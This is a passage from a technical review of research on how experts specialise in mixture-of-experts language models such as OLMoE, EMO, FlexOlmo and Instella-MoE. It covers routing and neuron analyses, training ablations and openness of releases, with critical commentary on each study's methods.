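These averages are closer to the random figure than to a single group, which is good evidence that experts don't each have one clearly defined subject. But one group out of 50 is a strict standard, because a broad subject such as medicine could cover several. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert. Two experts that share a subject must therefore divide its features between them, and their lists may then include less related ones.

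Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might mix subjects in this way. Unrelated subjects rarely appear together, so one expert can learn both with little interference. And if a batch contains only a few subjects, the load-balancing loss makes the router spread each subject over many experts. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE, whose batches of about 4 million tokens cover many subjects. It would be stronger if OLMoE's training balanced the load separately on each processor, which readers can check in the code.

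*The Expert Strikes Back* (April 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that experts perform narrow tasks. An expert in OLMoE's layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language scientists use. One in layer 1 continues chemical names such as "glutamine", and one in layer 14 completes the rules of role-playing games. The paper accepts that many experts specialise in one kind of text, but argues that the operation an expert performs describes it better than the subject of the text it processes.

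For each expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of two larger models, the researchers found the 20 passages where the expert contributed most to the model's internal vector. They measured contribution as the size of the expert's output times its routing weight, since an expert can run without changing the vector much. A language model read the passages and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. A second model then saw 10 passages where the expert was active and 10 where other experts were, and had to identify which ones fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

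Lasy and colleagues ran the same labelling method on OLMoE under different conditions and got an average score of 0.31. For 19% of the experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The results conflict, since both groups tested whether you can tell from a short label when an OLMoE expert is active. Most of the difference probably comes from the tests. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested its labels on passages where the experts were most active. Half of the passages were matches, so calling every passage a match would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues drew a wider range of passages and made 15% of them matches, which lowers that score to 0.26. They also told the judging model to be stricter.

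The second test is closer to what an expert usually does. A label that scores high on peak passages describes what an expert responds to most strongly, but the expert can also respond moderately to many other things. The paper's own method, which writes a longer description from 45 features per expert, reached 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. Even these descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained.

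*The Expert Strikes Back* also tests whether an expert affects the output. From each label, a language model wrote new sentences with a trigger word and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The test covered 10 random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences each. The chosen expert usually ranked first or among the top eight contributors to the target word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. The control is also weak, because the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, while random routing would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The cases where the expert ranked first are better evidence.

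In a separate measurement that did not use labels, the researchers grouped the model's vocabulary by similarity, using from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones. They then measured how far the words each OLMoE expert received, and the words it promoted, differed from the average for its layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence for promoted words rose sharply in the last layers, most of all with 5,000 groups. The researchers conclude that late experts specialise in tasks rather than domains.

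The rise in late layers is informative. The higher divergence with 5,000 groups than with 10 is less informative. Merging categories cannot increase this kind of divergence, so if the coarse grouping is roughly a merged version of the fine one, the fine one will score higher almost regardless of what the experts do. The gap does rule out the extreme case of an expert that responded only to broad topics, because it would score about the same on both groupings.

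The same paper compares single neurons in MoEs and dense models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, the researchers searched for the neuron that best predicted it. MoE neurons predicted the concepts better than neurons in dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B. The search somewhat favours MoEs because the researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, which makes prediction easier if the router has kept out most unrelated tokens.

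### The same word in different subjects

If routing depended only on token identity, an apparent domain expert would be one that handles words common in that domain. In a November 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues tested this by holding the words fixed. They measured neurons because several domains can share an expert while using different parts of it.

They used the final weights of six models, including the January 2025 chat version of OLMoE, and 128 texts from each of nine groups. The groups cover chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, plus code as free text. Neuron $i$ of expert $e$ gets the score

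$$I_i^e(D)=\lVert w_i^e\rVert\sqrt{\sum_{t\in D}\big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2}$$

for the texts $D$ of one group. Here $a_i^e(t)$ is how strongly the neuron responds to token $t$, $p^e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight, which is zero if the router did not pick it, and $\lVert w_i^e\rVert$ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the output. A neuron scores high if it adds a lot to the layer's output over the whole text.

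They then took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer and compared these sets across texts. In OLMoE, two separate text samples from the same group shared 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different groups shared 24%. Randomly chosen sets would share 6.25%. Across all six models, the figures were 58–74% within groups and 15–24% between them.

Part of this comes from routing, since a domain's top neurons sit mostly in a few experts. In OLMoE, the seven experts with the most top neurons held 64% of them. So Zhou and colleagues calculated how much two samples would overlap if each expert kept its number of top neurons but they were chosen at random within it. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Different samples from one domain therefore share top neurons within experts, as well as the experts themselves.

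The test of token identity included only tokens that occurred in all nine groups and in both halves of each group's texts. Few tokens met this condition. OLMoE had eight, which made up about 11% of the text.

| Model | Same group, all tokens (%) | Different groups, all tokens (%) | Same group, shared tokens (%) | Different groups, shared tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 85.7 | 48.2 |
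| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 71.7 | 28.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 33.0 |

With the tokens fixed, the overlap between different groups doubled in OLMoE, so shared words account for a good part of the neurons that domains have in common. But the same common tokens also use different neurons depending on the text around them. The gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 37 points in OLMoE, about three quarters of its original size, and at least 82% of the gap remained in the five other models.

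This is the best evidence in the dispute that context matters beyond vocabulary, and OpenMoE's routing analysis lacked this kind of test. It still supports a narrower claim than "experts specialise by domain". Eight very common tokens may not represent other tokens. The groups also differ in more than subject, because some are in Chinese and some are exam questions. Format alone had a large effect. Free text and multiple-choice questions from the same category shared only 35% of their top neurons on average across the models and four set sizes, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format.

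Routing partly matches the location of domain-specific neurons. Zhou and colleagues looked for experts that held an unusually large share of the neurons that only one domain uses. In OLMoE, these were 17% of the experts for a given domain. On new texts, they received 30% of that domain's routing and 17% of the routing from other domains, which is a clear but far from exclusive preference.

It is also hard to reconcile with the 87% overlap between domains that Wang and colleagues found in OLMoE. One study used mostly the last token of a question, while the other used whole texts. Running both analyses on the same tokens in the same version of OLMoE would show how much of the conflict remains.

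Finally, Zhou and colleagues switched off the 10% of neurons that scored highest for chat. OLMoE's score on WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, fell from 67.7% to about 52%, close to chance. Switching off the same number of low-scoring neurons left it at 67.4%. The high-scoring neurons clearly matter to the model, but finding out whether they matter only to chat would require comparing the damage on unrelated tasks.

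### Tracking routes through pretraining

All of these results describe finished models, but Ai2 also released 244 OLMoE checkpoints and the training data, which allowed outsiders to study when specialisation appears. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used them to look for grokking, or delayed generalisation. Small networks trained repeatedly on the same puzzle sometimes memorise the training examples and learn to solve new ones only much later. A large language model sees most of its data about once, so it was unclear whether anything similar would happen.

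They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and 10,000 training samples from each of four areas: mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry. They counted a sample as memorised from the first checkpoint where its prediction error was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks.

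Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many samples, and mathematics and code needed more memorisation than the other areas. The researchers also grouped training samples by when the model memorised them and benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched groups, accuracy jumped well after the training error had levelled off.

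The jump in accuracy comes partly from how the questions are grouped. If a group contains the questions that the model starts to answer reliably at a certain step, its accuracy will rise sharply at that step. "Memorised" is also imprecise here, because a sample can have a low error even before the model trains on it if the text is easy to predict.

The samples for commonsense, one of the four areas, came from a collection of books that isn't among the seven sources Ai2 lists for OLMoE's training mix, so the model may never have trained on them. The mathematics and code samples do come from sources in the mix.

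Li, Fan and Zhou's main contribution is a way to follow a sample's *pathway*, the list of experts that process it, through training. For each layer, they ranked the experts by average routing weight over the sample's tokens and kept the top ones until they covered 70% of the weight. They then joined the lists for all 16 layers into one sequence. The distance between two samples is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For example, if one sample goes through experts 3 and 1 in the first layer and expert 4 in the second, and another differs only in using expert 2 instead of expert 1, the distance is 1.

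Early in pretraining, nearly all samples took the same route. The routes spread apart as the model learned, then came back together after the training error on those samples levelled off. Similar samples came to share more of their routes. The routes converged most in the early layers and kept growing apart in the last layer.

A second measure, pathway consistency, follows one sample from layer to layer. Each expert has a row of numbers in the router that serves as its address. The measure averages these addresses in each layer, using the sample's routing weights, and is high when the averages in neighbouring layers point in similar directions. It also rose after memorisation. The measure assumes that addresses from different layers are comparable, although nothing in the model's design requires them to be.

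Li, Fan and Zhou propose using the two measures to monitor generalisation with little computation and without benchmarks. Across the four areas, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with pathway distance and 0.92 to 0.99 with consistency. Training loss was a much weaker indicator of accuracy.

The correlations use only the very few checkpoints after accuracy began its lasting rise. In mathematics and chemistry, some rank correlations have an absolute value of 0.9487, which is what four checkpoints in order give when two tie, and the others are also consistent with four checkpoints. With four points, anything that changes steadily will match accuracy just as well, including the number of training steps. The distance also can't be interpreted by itself, because routes were nearly identical at the very start, when the model could do almost nothing.

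They support the idea with a theorem about a one-layer MoE in a simplified mathematical setting. Let $H$ be a matrix that records how similarly the model treats each pair of $n$ inputs, based on the experts they share and what those experts compute. The *effective dimension* is

$$d=\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and Tr adds up the diagonal. If the model treats all inputs alike, $d$ is below 1, and if it treats them all as unrelated, $d$ can approach $n$. One part of the bound on the error for new inputs grows with $d/n$, so shared routes lower it. Another part grows when the model fits the data badly, which is why identical routes at the start of training bring no benefit. The theorem makes the link plausible, but OLMoE has 16 layers and trains under conditions that the proof doesn't cover.

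Thousands of other checkpoint comparisons would be possible on modest hardware. For *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 11 of the 244 checkpoints on one laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, loading them one at a time.

Reblitz-Richardson studied moral content using 240 pairs of sentences, each with a moral and a neutral version, from an existing set of 1,200 pairs. For every expert in every layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the expert's output to tell the two versions apart. In the final model, 1,020 of the 1,024 probes were right more than 75% of the time, and in the best layer every probe was above 84%. The router hardly distinguished moral from neutral sentences.

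The results were similar throughout training. The probes reached 92.1% accuracy in the best layer at step 5,000, compared with 93.7% at step 1,200,000. Accuracy was almost equal across experts at all 11 checkpoints, and the five best experts at one checkpoint were mostly different from those at the next. The paper concludes that specialisation never emerges.

That conclusion is too broad, since the probes concern only moral content. The method also makes specialisation hard to see. It skips the router and runs all 64 experts on the same input, including experts the router would never have chosen. The input already encodes that the sentence is moral, so a probe can succeed on any expert that passes this information along. The comparison of routing between moral and neutral sentences is more relevant, and it does suggest that OLMoE has no moral experts.

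The probes also lost their accuracy under much less random noise in OLMoE than in OLMo-2 1B, a dense model from Ai2. The difference is 4.2 times in the paper's text and 5.1 times in a chart caption. Reblitz-Richardson attributes it to the small output of MoE layers, which was on average 74 times smaller than that of the dense layers. Comparing two models can't isolate this cause, but the result suggests that information that is easy to read from a model can also be easy to destroy.

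Zhou and colleagues also examined OLMoE's checkpoints, and their results don't fit the claim that specialisation never emerges. The top neurons for different domains were already distinct at the first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. Neuron rankings drifted between neighbouring checkpoints, and the changes accumulated until the first and last rankings had a correlation of only 0.34. In many cases, neurons inside the experts changed rank from one checkpoint to the next while at most 5% of the routing moved between experts.

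### What each study needed

The dispute over specialisation in finished models needed only open weights. Sceptics and defenders both used models whose developers never released the training data. Lasy and colleagues used OLMoE's data, which made their autoencoders more faithful to the model, but they could have used other text. The final weights alone could not have shown when routes or neurons settled. Only Li, Fan and Zhou also needed samples of the training data, because they had to know what the model had trained on.

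| Study | Released files it used | Finding | Possible with open weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Final weights of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3 | A few experts hold much of the routing weight in every domain | Yes |
| Lasy and colleagues | Final weights of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, OLMoE's training data, public autoencoders | Little preference for Pile subsets in gpt-oss-20b; experts cover many unrelated small subjects | Yes, with autoencoders trained on other text |
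| *The Expert Strikes Back* | Final weights of OLMoE and other models | Late experts promote narrow sets of words | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, finished models | Final weights of six models | Domains use different neurons even for the same tokens | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, training | Checkpoints of OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella | Neurons keep changing rank after routing settles | No |
| Li, Fan and Zhou | Ten OLMoE checkpoints and samples of training data | Routes of similar samples converge after memorisation | No |
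| Reblitz-Richardson, finished models | Final weights of OLMoE and OLMo-2 1B | No moral experts; moral content is easier to disrupt in OLMoE | Yes |
| Reblitz-Richardson, training | 11 OLMoE checkpoints | Moral content is readable from all experts at every checkpoint | No |

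## EMO and other experiments that need new training runs

OLMoE's released weights show that one expert receives nearly every arXiv token, but they don't show why. The amount of scientific text in the training data, the small size of the experts, the load-balancing loss or chance could each have produced that expert, and nobody can vary any of these after training. To find out whether a training rule causes specialisation, researchers therefore need to run an ablation, training one model with the rule and another without it.

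Researchers can also switch off experts in a finished model to see whether a task depends on them. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a preregistered test of this kind on an MoE with 218 billion parameters. The researchers looked for modularity, meaning groups of experts that each serve one kind of task. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared when they varied the texts, the measure and the statistical threshold. This result covers one finished model and doesn't show whether developers could have trained a similar model to be modular.

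### A shared pool of experts for each document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ai2, tested this with new training runs in *EMO*. They reasoned that the tokens of one document usually share a subject, so making them share experts too might lead different experts to specialize in different subjects. The method needs to know where each document begins and ends, but it doesn't need subject labels.

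In each layer, the router first gives every token in the document its usual probabilities over all the experts. The training code averages these probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool, $\mathcal{D}$. It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\mathcal{D}=\text{top-}d\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big),\qquad \hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}}p_t(j)}\quad\text{for } i\in\mathcal{D}$$

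Each token picks its $k$ experts using $\hat p_t$. Here is a three-token document in a layer with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Experts 1 and 3 form the pool. Token 3 would have gone to expert 4, but now it goes to expert 1, with a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

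The pool size varies randomly by document, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose. In shorter trial runs, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU when it kept 32 experts and 33.6% when it had all 128. Training with random pool sizes gave 37.0% and 38.1%, respectively.

The average covers the whole document, so the routing of an early token depends on later ones, as it does in expert choice. Here, though, the pool probably reveals little about those later tokens beyond the document's subject.

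The rule can conflict with the load-balancing loss, which many training programs compute separately on each GPU, over a few documents at a time. Computed this way, the loss spreads a document's tokens across more experts while the pool concentrates them in fewer, and this made training unstable. The team fixed the problem by counting expert use across all GPUs, so that documents on different subjects could balance one another.

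Wang, Bhagia and Min also report that OLMoE balanced its load within each GPU's small batch of at most about 16,000 tokens. This supports Lasy and colleagues' suggestion that the load-balancing loss is one reason OLMoE's experts handle unrelated subjects.

### The comparison with a standard MoE

EMO has 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters, with 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. The team trained it on 1 trillion tokens of OLMoE's data mix and annealed it on another 50 billion. They also trained a standard MoE with the same architecture, data and number of tokens, but without the pool rule. A second such pair was trained on 130 billion tokens.

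| Model | Training tokens | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five question-answering tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 5 trillion | 63.5 | 57.6 | 42.8 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Standard MoE | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Standard MoE | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
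| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

OLMoE's 42.8% on MMLU is far below the 54.1% in its own paper, so the two teams must have tested it differently. Only comparisons within the table are safe. In both pairs of runs, EMO is slightly behind the standard MoE on four of the five measures and slightly ahead on MMLU. This suggests that the rule causes a small but real loss in performance, although Wang, Bhagia and Min say that EMO matches the standard MoE.

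The standard MoE did about as well as OLMoE after training on a fifth as many tokens. It has twice as many experts, and the team changed the normalisation and added the shared expert. They credit the shared expert with an improvement, but their comparison hardly supports this. With a fixed pool size, the shared expert raised MMLU by 1.7 points when all experts were available but lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points for every smaller subset. OLMoE's finding that a shared expert makes little difference at this size still looks right.

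The larger effect appeared when the team deleted most of the experts. For each subject area in MMLU, they ran sample questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and kept only the top ones. With 32 of 128 experts left, the model stores about 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 32 experts and 3 points with 16, while the standard MoE lost about 10 and 15.

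The two models differ in the training rule, so this is good evidence that the rule made the subsets usable. Each condition had one run, but a difference of this size is unlikely to come from the random seed. A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the standard MoE only when the subsets were fairly large. In the 130-billion-token runs, EMO's 32-expert subsets also matched or beat a standard MoE trained with only 32 experts.

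EMO's small subsets did badly on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes leftover subjects, and small models trained from scratch beat them there. This fits the idea that each subset covers a limited range. The averages above leave the category out, which is reasonable for a test of specialised use, but someone whose questions range widely would need the full model.

The team also tried applying the rule late. They took the standard MoE after 1 trillion tokens and used the pools only during the final 50 billion. These are the MMLU scores:

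| Experts kept | EMO | Standard MoE with pools only in the last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late version, after about 5% of the training tokens, lost 3.5 points at 32 experts, compared with about 10 for the standard MoE. Routing in OpenMoE and OLMoE settled early, but those models kept the same routing rule throughout. This experiment suggests that a new rule can still reorganise the experts late in training.

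An earlier model, ModuleFormer, had the same aim, but its developers compared it only with dense models. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, their version did no better than a standard MoE and degraded badly with fewer than 40% of its experts.

### Topics or surface tokens

To see what EMO's experts had specialized in, the team grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 training documents into 32 clusters by routing probabilities. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote a short description of each cluster. The standard MoE's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", and each document's tokens were scattered across many of them. EMO's had descriptions such as health, news reporting and US politics, and most of a document's tokens fell into one cluster. In an example from the announcement, Ai2's *EMO* (2026), nearly every token of a health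 article lands in EMO's health cluster, while the standard model's top cluster for the same article is possessives and definite articles.

Part of this follows from the training rule, which makes tokens in the same document share experts. The rule doesn't require two different health articles to share them, so clusters that group many documents on one subject are the more informative result.

A second analysis used web pages that another project had sorted into 24 topics. The team averaged expert activity for each topic and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. Most pairs of topics scored above 0.6 in the standard MoE and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers, and related topics remained more similar to each other. The paper gives the sample as 20 million documents, but the released script reads about 20 million tokens,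 which is probably the correct figure.

The deletion tests could have a simpler explanation. EMO often trained with many experts unavailable, so it may just have learned to work without them. But accuracy with random subsets quickly fell to chance, so it matters which experts remain. A stricter test would be to try the subset chosen for history on physics questions, which anyone can do with the released weights.

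### The release and the compute behind it

Ai2's *EMO* code repository lists eight models with their training scripts, including both 1-trillion-token models, the 130-billion-token models, and the standard MoE before and after the late use of pools. There is no series of intermediate checkpoints like OLMoE's, so a study of when EMO's topics emerged would need a new run. The training data is OLMoE's public mix, but the scripts read a tokenized copy on Ai2's internal storage. Ai2 has promised to publish that copy, but until it does, outsiders have to tokenize the data themselves.

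The scripts can submit jobs to Beaker, Ai2's system for running work on its own clusters, which suggests that Ai2 supplied most of the compute. The US Office of Naval Research, Nvidia's academic grant programme, Ai2 and Apple supported the research. Each of the two main runs would take about 12,000 GPU-hours at OLMoE's training speed, and probably more because EMO stores twice as many parameters as OLMoE. Even this team tuned the learning rate and the balancing weight one after the other, in tenfold steps, to save compute.

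### Experts trained on private data

In EMO, specialisation results from a general rule. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) imposed it in *FlexOlmo* by training each expert on different data. They designed the method for organisations, such as hospitals, that have useful text but can't share it.

Ai2 first trains a dense model with 7 billion parameters on public web text and gives it to every data owner. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward layers to make two experts per layer, freezes one copy along with the rest of the model, and trains the other on private data. The owner also trains the new expert's row in the router matrix, and shares only the new expert and its row. Anyone can then combine several owners' experts and rows into one MoE, or remove an owner's data from the model by deleting that owner's expert and row.

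Training with the frozen copy greatly improved the merged model. In an experiment with four experts, the merged model averaged 46.7 over eight groups of tests, but only 38.8 when owners trained their experts without the frozen copy. The public model alone scored 36.9. Briefly tuning the router on public data raised the merged model's score to 47.8. A standard MoE trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart still gave a lower score than the larger joint run.

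In these experiments Ai2 acted as every data owner. The seven "closed" datasets covered news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts, and several came from public collections.

FlexOlmo lets an open model include experts trained on private data. Outsiders can run such an expert, delete it or study its routing, but they can't retrain it or search its training data for test questions. When preparing the Reddit set, which Ai2 controlled, the team used questions from the MMLU test to select 151 discussion groups, then had a language model rewrite the posts as exam questions. The resulting expert scored about the same on MMLU as the public model (56.1% against 55.9%), so this probably did little harm to the results. But readers know how the set was prepared only because Shi and colleagues described it.

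The release already has a gap of this kind. The final model in the paper has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, while the downloadable one has seven experts and 33 billion. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlexMoRE* that the expert trained on educational text isn't public.

The released model also scores lower than the paper's. Without router tuning, the paper's eight-expert model averages 51.3. The download page, Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T*, gives 39.3 for the released seven-expert version, which is below the public model's 42.4. Pirchert and colleagues tested the released model with different numbers of active experts. With all seven active, their scores are within 0.3 points of the page's on five of the six groups of tests they ran, so the page's low figure probably comes from running every expert at once. With four active, the six groups average 45.5, still below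 the paper's 50.1 for the same groups. Outsiders can't tell how much of that difference comes from the missing expert.

Pirchert and colleagues in Denmark also worked from the weights alone. Ai2 had no part in the work, according to its *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). Pirchert's team subtracted the public expert from each private one and kept a compressed version of the difference. This shrank the model from 33 to 11 billion parameters and raised its average score from 45.5 to 47.2, without any training. Their tests leave out news writing, poetry, code and scientific papers, where the private experts helped most, so the compression may have hurt performance more than the average suggests.

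The data isn't completely private either. Shi and colleagues gave the models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and counted how many they could complete almost word for word. The merged model completed 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on the set. They consider this close to an upper limit because the mathematics set was the smallest and its expert trained on the data three times. But their statistics list 9.9 billion tokens for Reddit and 20.3 billion for mathematics, so the Reddit expert may have trained on its data more times.

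### A testbed where the right answer is known

Ordinary training data has no agreed division into subjects, so it is hard to say how specialised an expert is. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a dataset with an obvious division by using equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic.

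Their basic model has a single layer with 32 experts and activates 4 per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. They measure specialisation by *routing purity*:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\frac{\max_{d} f_i^{d}}{f_i}$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of all tokens that expert $i$ receives, and $f_i^d$ is the part of that share from language $d$. If 80 of every 100 tokens an expert receives are Korean, it contributes 0.8. If every expert received an even mixture of the eight languages, purity would be 0.125.

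High purity is easy to reach if a few experts receive all the tokens, so the researchers also measure *utilisation*, the sum of $\min(f_i, 1/E)$ over all experts. If four experts receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens, utilisation is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. It is 1 when every expert receives the same share.

The comparison included a *reference router*, which sends tokens to the experts for their language. Digits, punctuation and many names occur in every language, so the router did this for only half of the tokens. These were the tokens whose language a small classifier, seeing one token at a time, guessed correctly with the most confidence. The router chose experts freely for the rest. This model predicted text better than every model with a fully learned router. Forcing all tokens into their language's experts gave the worst result. These results are causal evidence that specialisation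 can improve a model and that too much of it hurts.

Falke and colleagues then trained 98 versions that differed in the balancing method, its strength and its scope, meaning the number of text sequences over which the load had to be even. Scope mattered most. When each sequence had to be balanced by itself, the model could gain purity only by losing utilisation, since each sequence was in one language. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed both to rise. Four balancing methods did about equally well at a large scope. Capacity limits that drop tokens, as in OpenMoE, prevented specialisation.

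Purity in this testbed measures something narrower than specialisation by topic in EMO. Languages with different scripts mostly use different tokens, so a router that sorted only by token identity would look highly specialised. The testbed can show how balancing interferes with specialisation, but not whether experts specialise by subject.

### From small models to large ones

To check the result at scale, Falke and colleagues trained three models with 9.6 billion total parameters, each on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, Ai2's data mix for its OLMo 3 models. One model balanced over 4 sequences, one over 16 and one over 64. All had a utilisation of about 0.96, but the models with larger scopes predicted held-out text better, most clearly for scientific papers and mathematics.

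This is fairly good evidence that the effect of scope carries over. The researchers couldn't measure purity on Dolma 3, which has no clean domains, so they inferred better specialisation from the lower loss. The large runs also don't test whether the balancing method still makes little difference at that size. EMO independently supports the result on scope, since it also needed wide balancing to train stably.

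The researchers also trained all 98 small versions on Dolma 3. A combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation with validation loss of −0.80 in the testbed but only −0.28 on Dolma 3, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with a lower loss. A small run on ordinary data can therefore miss a setting that matters later. Li and colleagues' finding that most balancing settings perform about equally well should be treated with caution for this reason, because they compared small models on ordinary data. Marin's runs provide a broader test of predictions from small models.

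### What a group with a few GPUs can test

These are rough times for one run on a server with eight H100 GPUs:

| Question | Starting point | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a balancing method or scope reduce specialisation by language? | Random weights, testbed model | 10.5 billion | 4 hours |
| Can a late change of routing rule make experts modular? | Released standard MoE from EMO | 50 billion | 3 days |
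| Does a shared pool produce topics when used from the start? | Random weights, EMO's design | 130 billion | 8 days |
| Can an expert trained on separate data join an existing model? | Released FlexOlmo public model | 50 billion | 10 days |
| Does EMO's result hold after full training? | Random weights, EMO's design | 1 trillion | 2 months |
| Does balancing scope matter in a 9.6-billion-parameter model? | Random weights | 2 trillion | 4 months |

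The EMO and 9.6-billion-parameter estimates assume OLMoE's training speed, so the real times would probably be longer. The FlexOlmo estimate scales down the three days Ai2 took to train the public model on 512 GPUs. The testbed estimate assumes the chips run at a third of their peak speed. It also includes the output layer, which has ten times as many parameters as the 50 million active parameters the paper counts.

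A small group can therefore afford the first four experiments, including repeats with different random seeds. The released checkpoint from just before annealing is especially useful because Ai2 has already paid for training on the first trillion tokens. One experiment could start from that checkpoint and apply the pool rule to groups of unrelated paragraphs instead of whole documents. If small subsets of experts then worked just as well, EMO's advantage would come from training with fewer experts, not from the shared subject of each document.

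## Instella-MoE and Trinity Large compared

Small groups can build on EMO because Ai2 published its weights and training scripts and named the data. Two larger MoEs from 2026 differ in this respect. The chip maker AMD released Instella-MoE in September, with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, and calls it fully open. Arcee AI, an American start-up, released Trinity Large early in the year, with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, and calls it open-weight. AMD trained on 7.1 trillion tokens and Arcee on 17 trillion. Because Trinity Large also has more active parameters, training it took about eleven times as much computation.

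### What AMD published at each stage

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, divide the training into six stages. AMD released the weights from the end of each.

| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens from eight public collections of web text, code, mathematics and other text |
| Mid-training | About 100 billion tokens, based on a mix Ai2 made for Olmo 3 |
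| Long-context training | About 194 billion tokens of long documents from Ai2, then 20 billion of mathematics, code and reasoning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.9 million conversations, then a selection of 512,000 |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, from Ai2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts from Ai2, mainly on following instructions |

AMD also published the code, the settings for each stage and what it calls the data mixtures. Anyone retraining the model has to download the training text itself from NVIDIA, Ai2 and several research groups, and some of it may have changed by then, as happened with OpenMoE's data. The report doesn't give the proportions of the eight pretraining collections, and AMD refers readers to its code repository for them.

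Supervised fine-tuning is the hardest stage to repeat. For its last phase, a judge model graded Instella-MoE's answers and described each mistake, and a larger model turned these descriptions into search queries for training examples. Examples chosen this way raised the average over eleven tests to 74.4, compared with 72.9 for a random selection. The report prints the prompts but doesn't name either model or list the chosen examples, so an outsider who follows the method will get a different set.

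The Instella-MoE release also includes only one pretraining checkpoint, from the end of pretraining, and the list of released items doesn't include logs. Outside researchers therefore can't use it to study when routing settles, the way Muennighoff and colleagues did with OLMoE.

The licence on AMD's download page, *Instella MoE 16B A3B SFT*, allows only academic and research use of the weights. Instella-MoE's data is more open than the Open Source AI Definition requires, but the model would still fail because the definition also requires that anyone may use a system for any purpose.

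### Results against OLMoE and Olmo 3 7B

AMD tested its model against OLMoE and Olmo 3 7B, Ai2's fully open dense model.

| | OLMoE | Olmo 3 7B | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 1.3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Average of 13 tests, base model | 61.9 | 70.1 | 76.7 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 56.4 | 67.8 |
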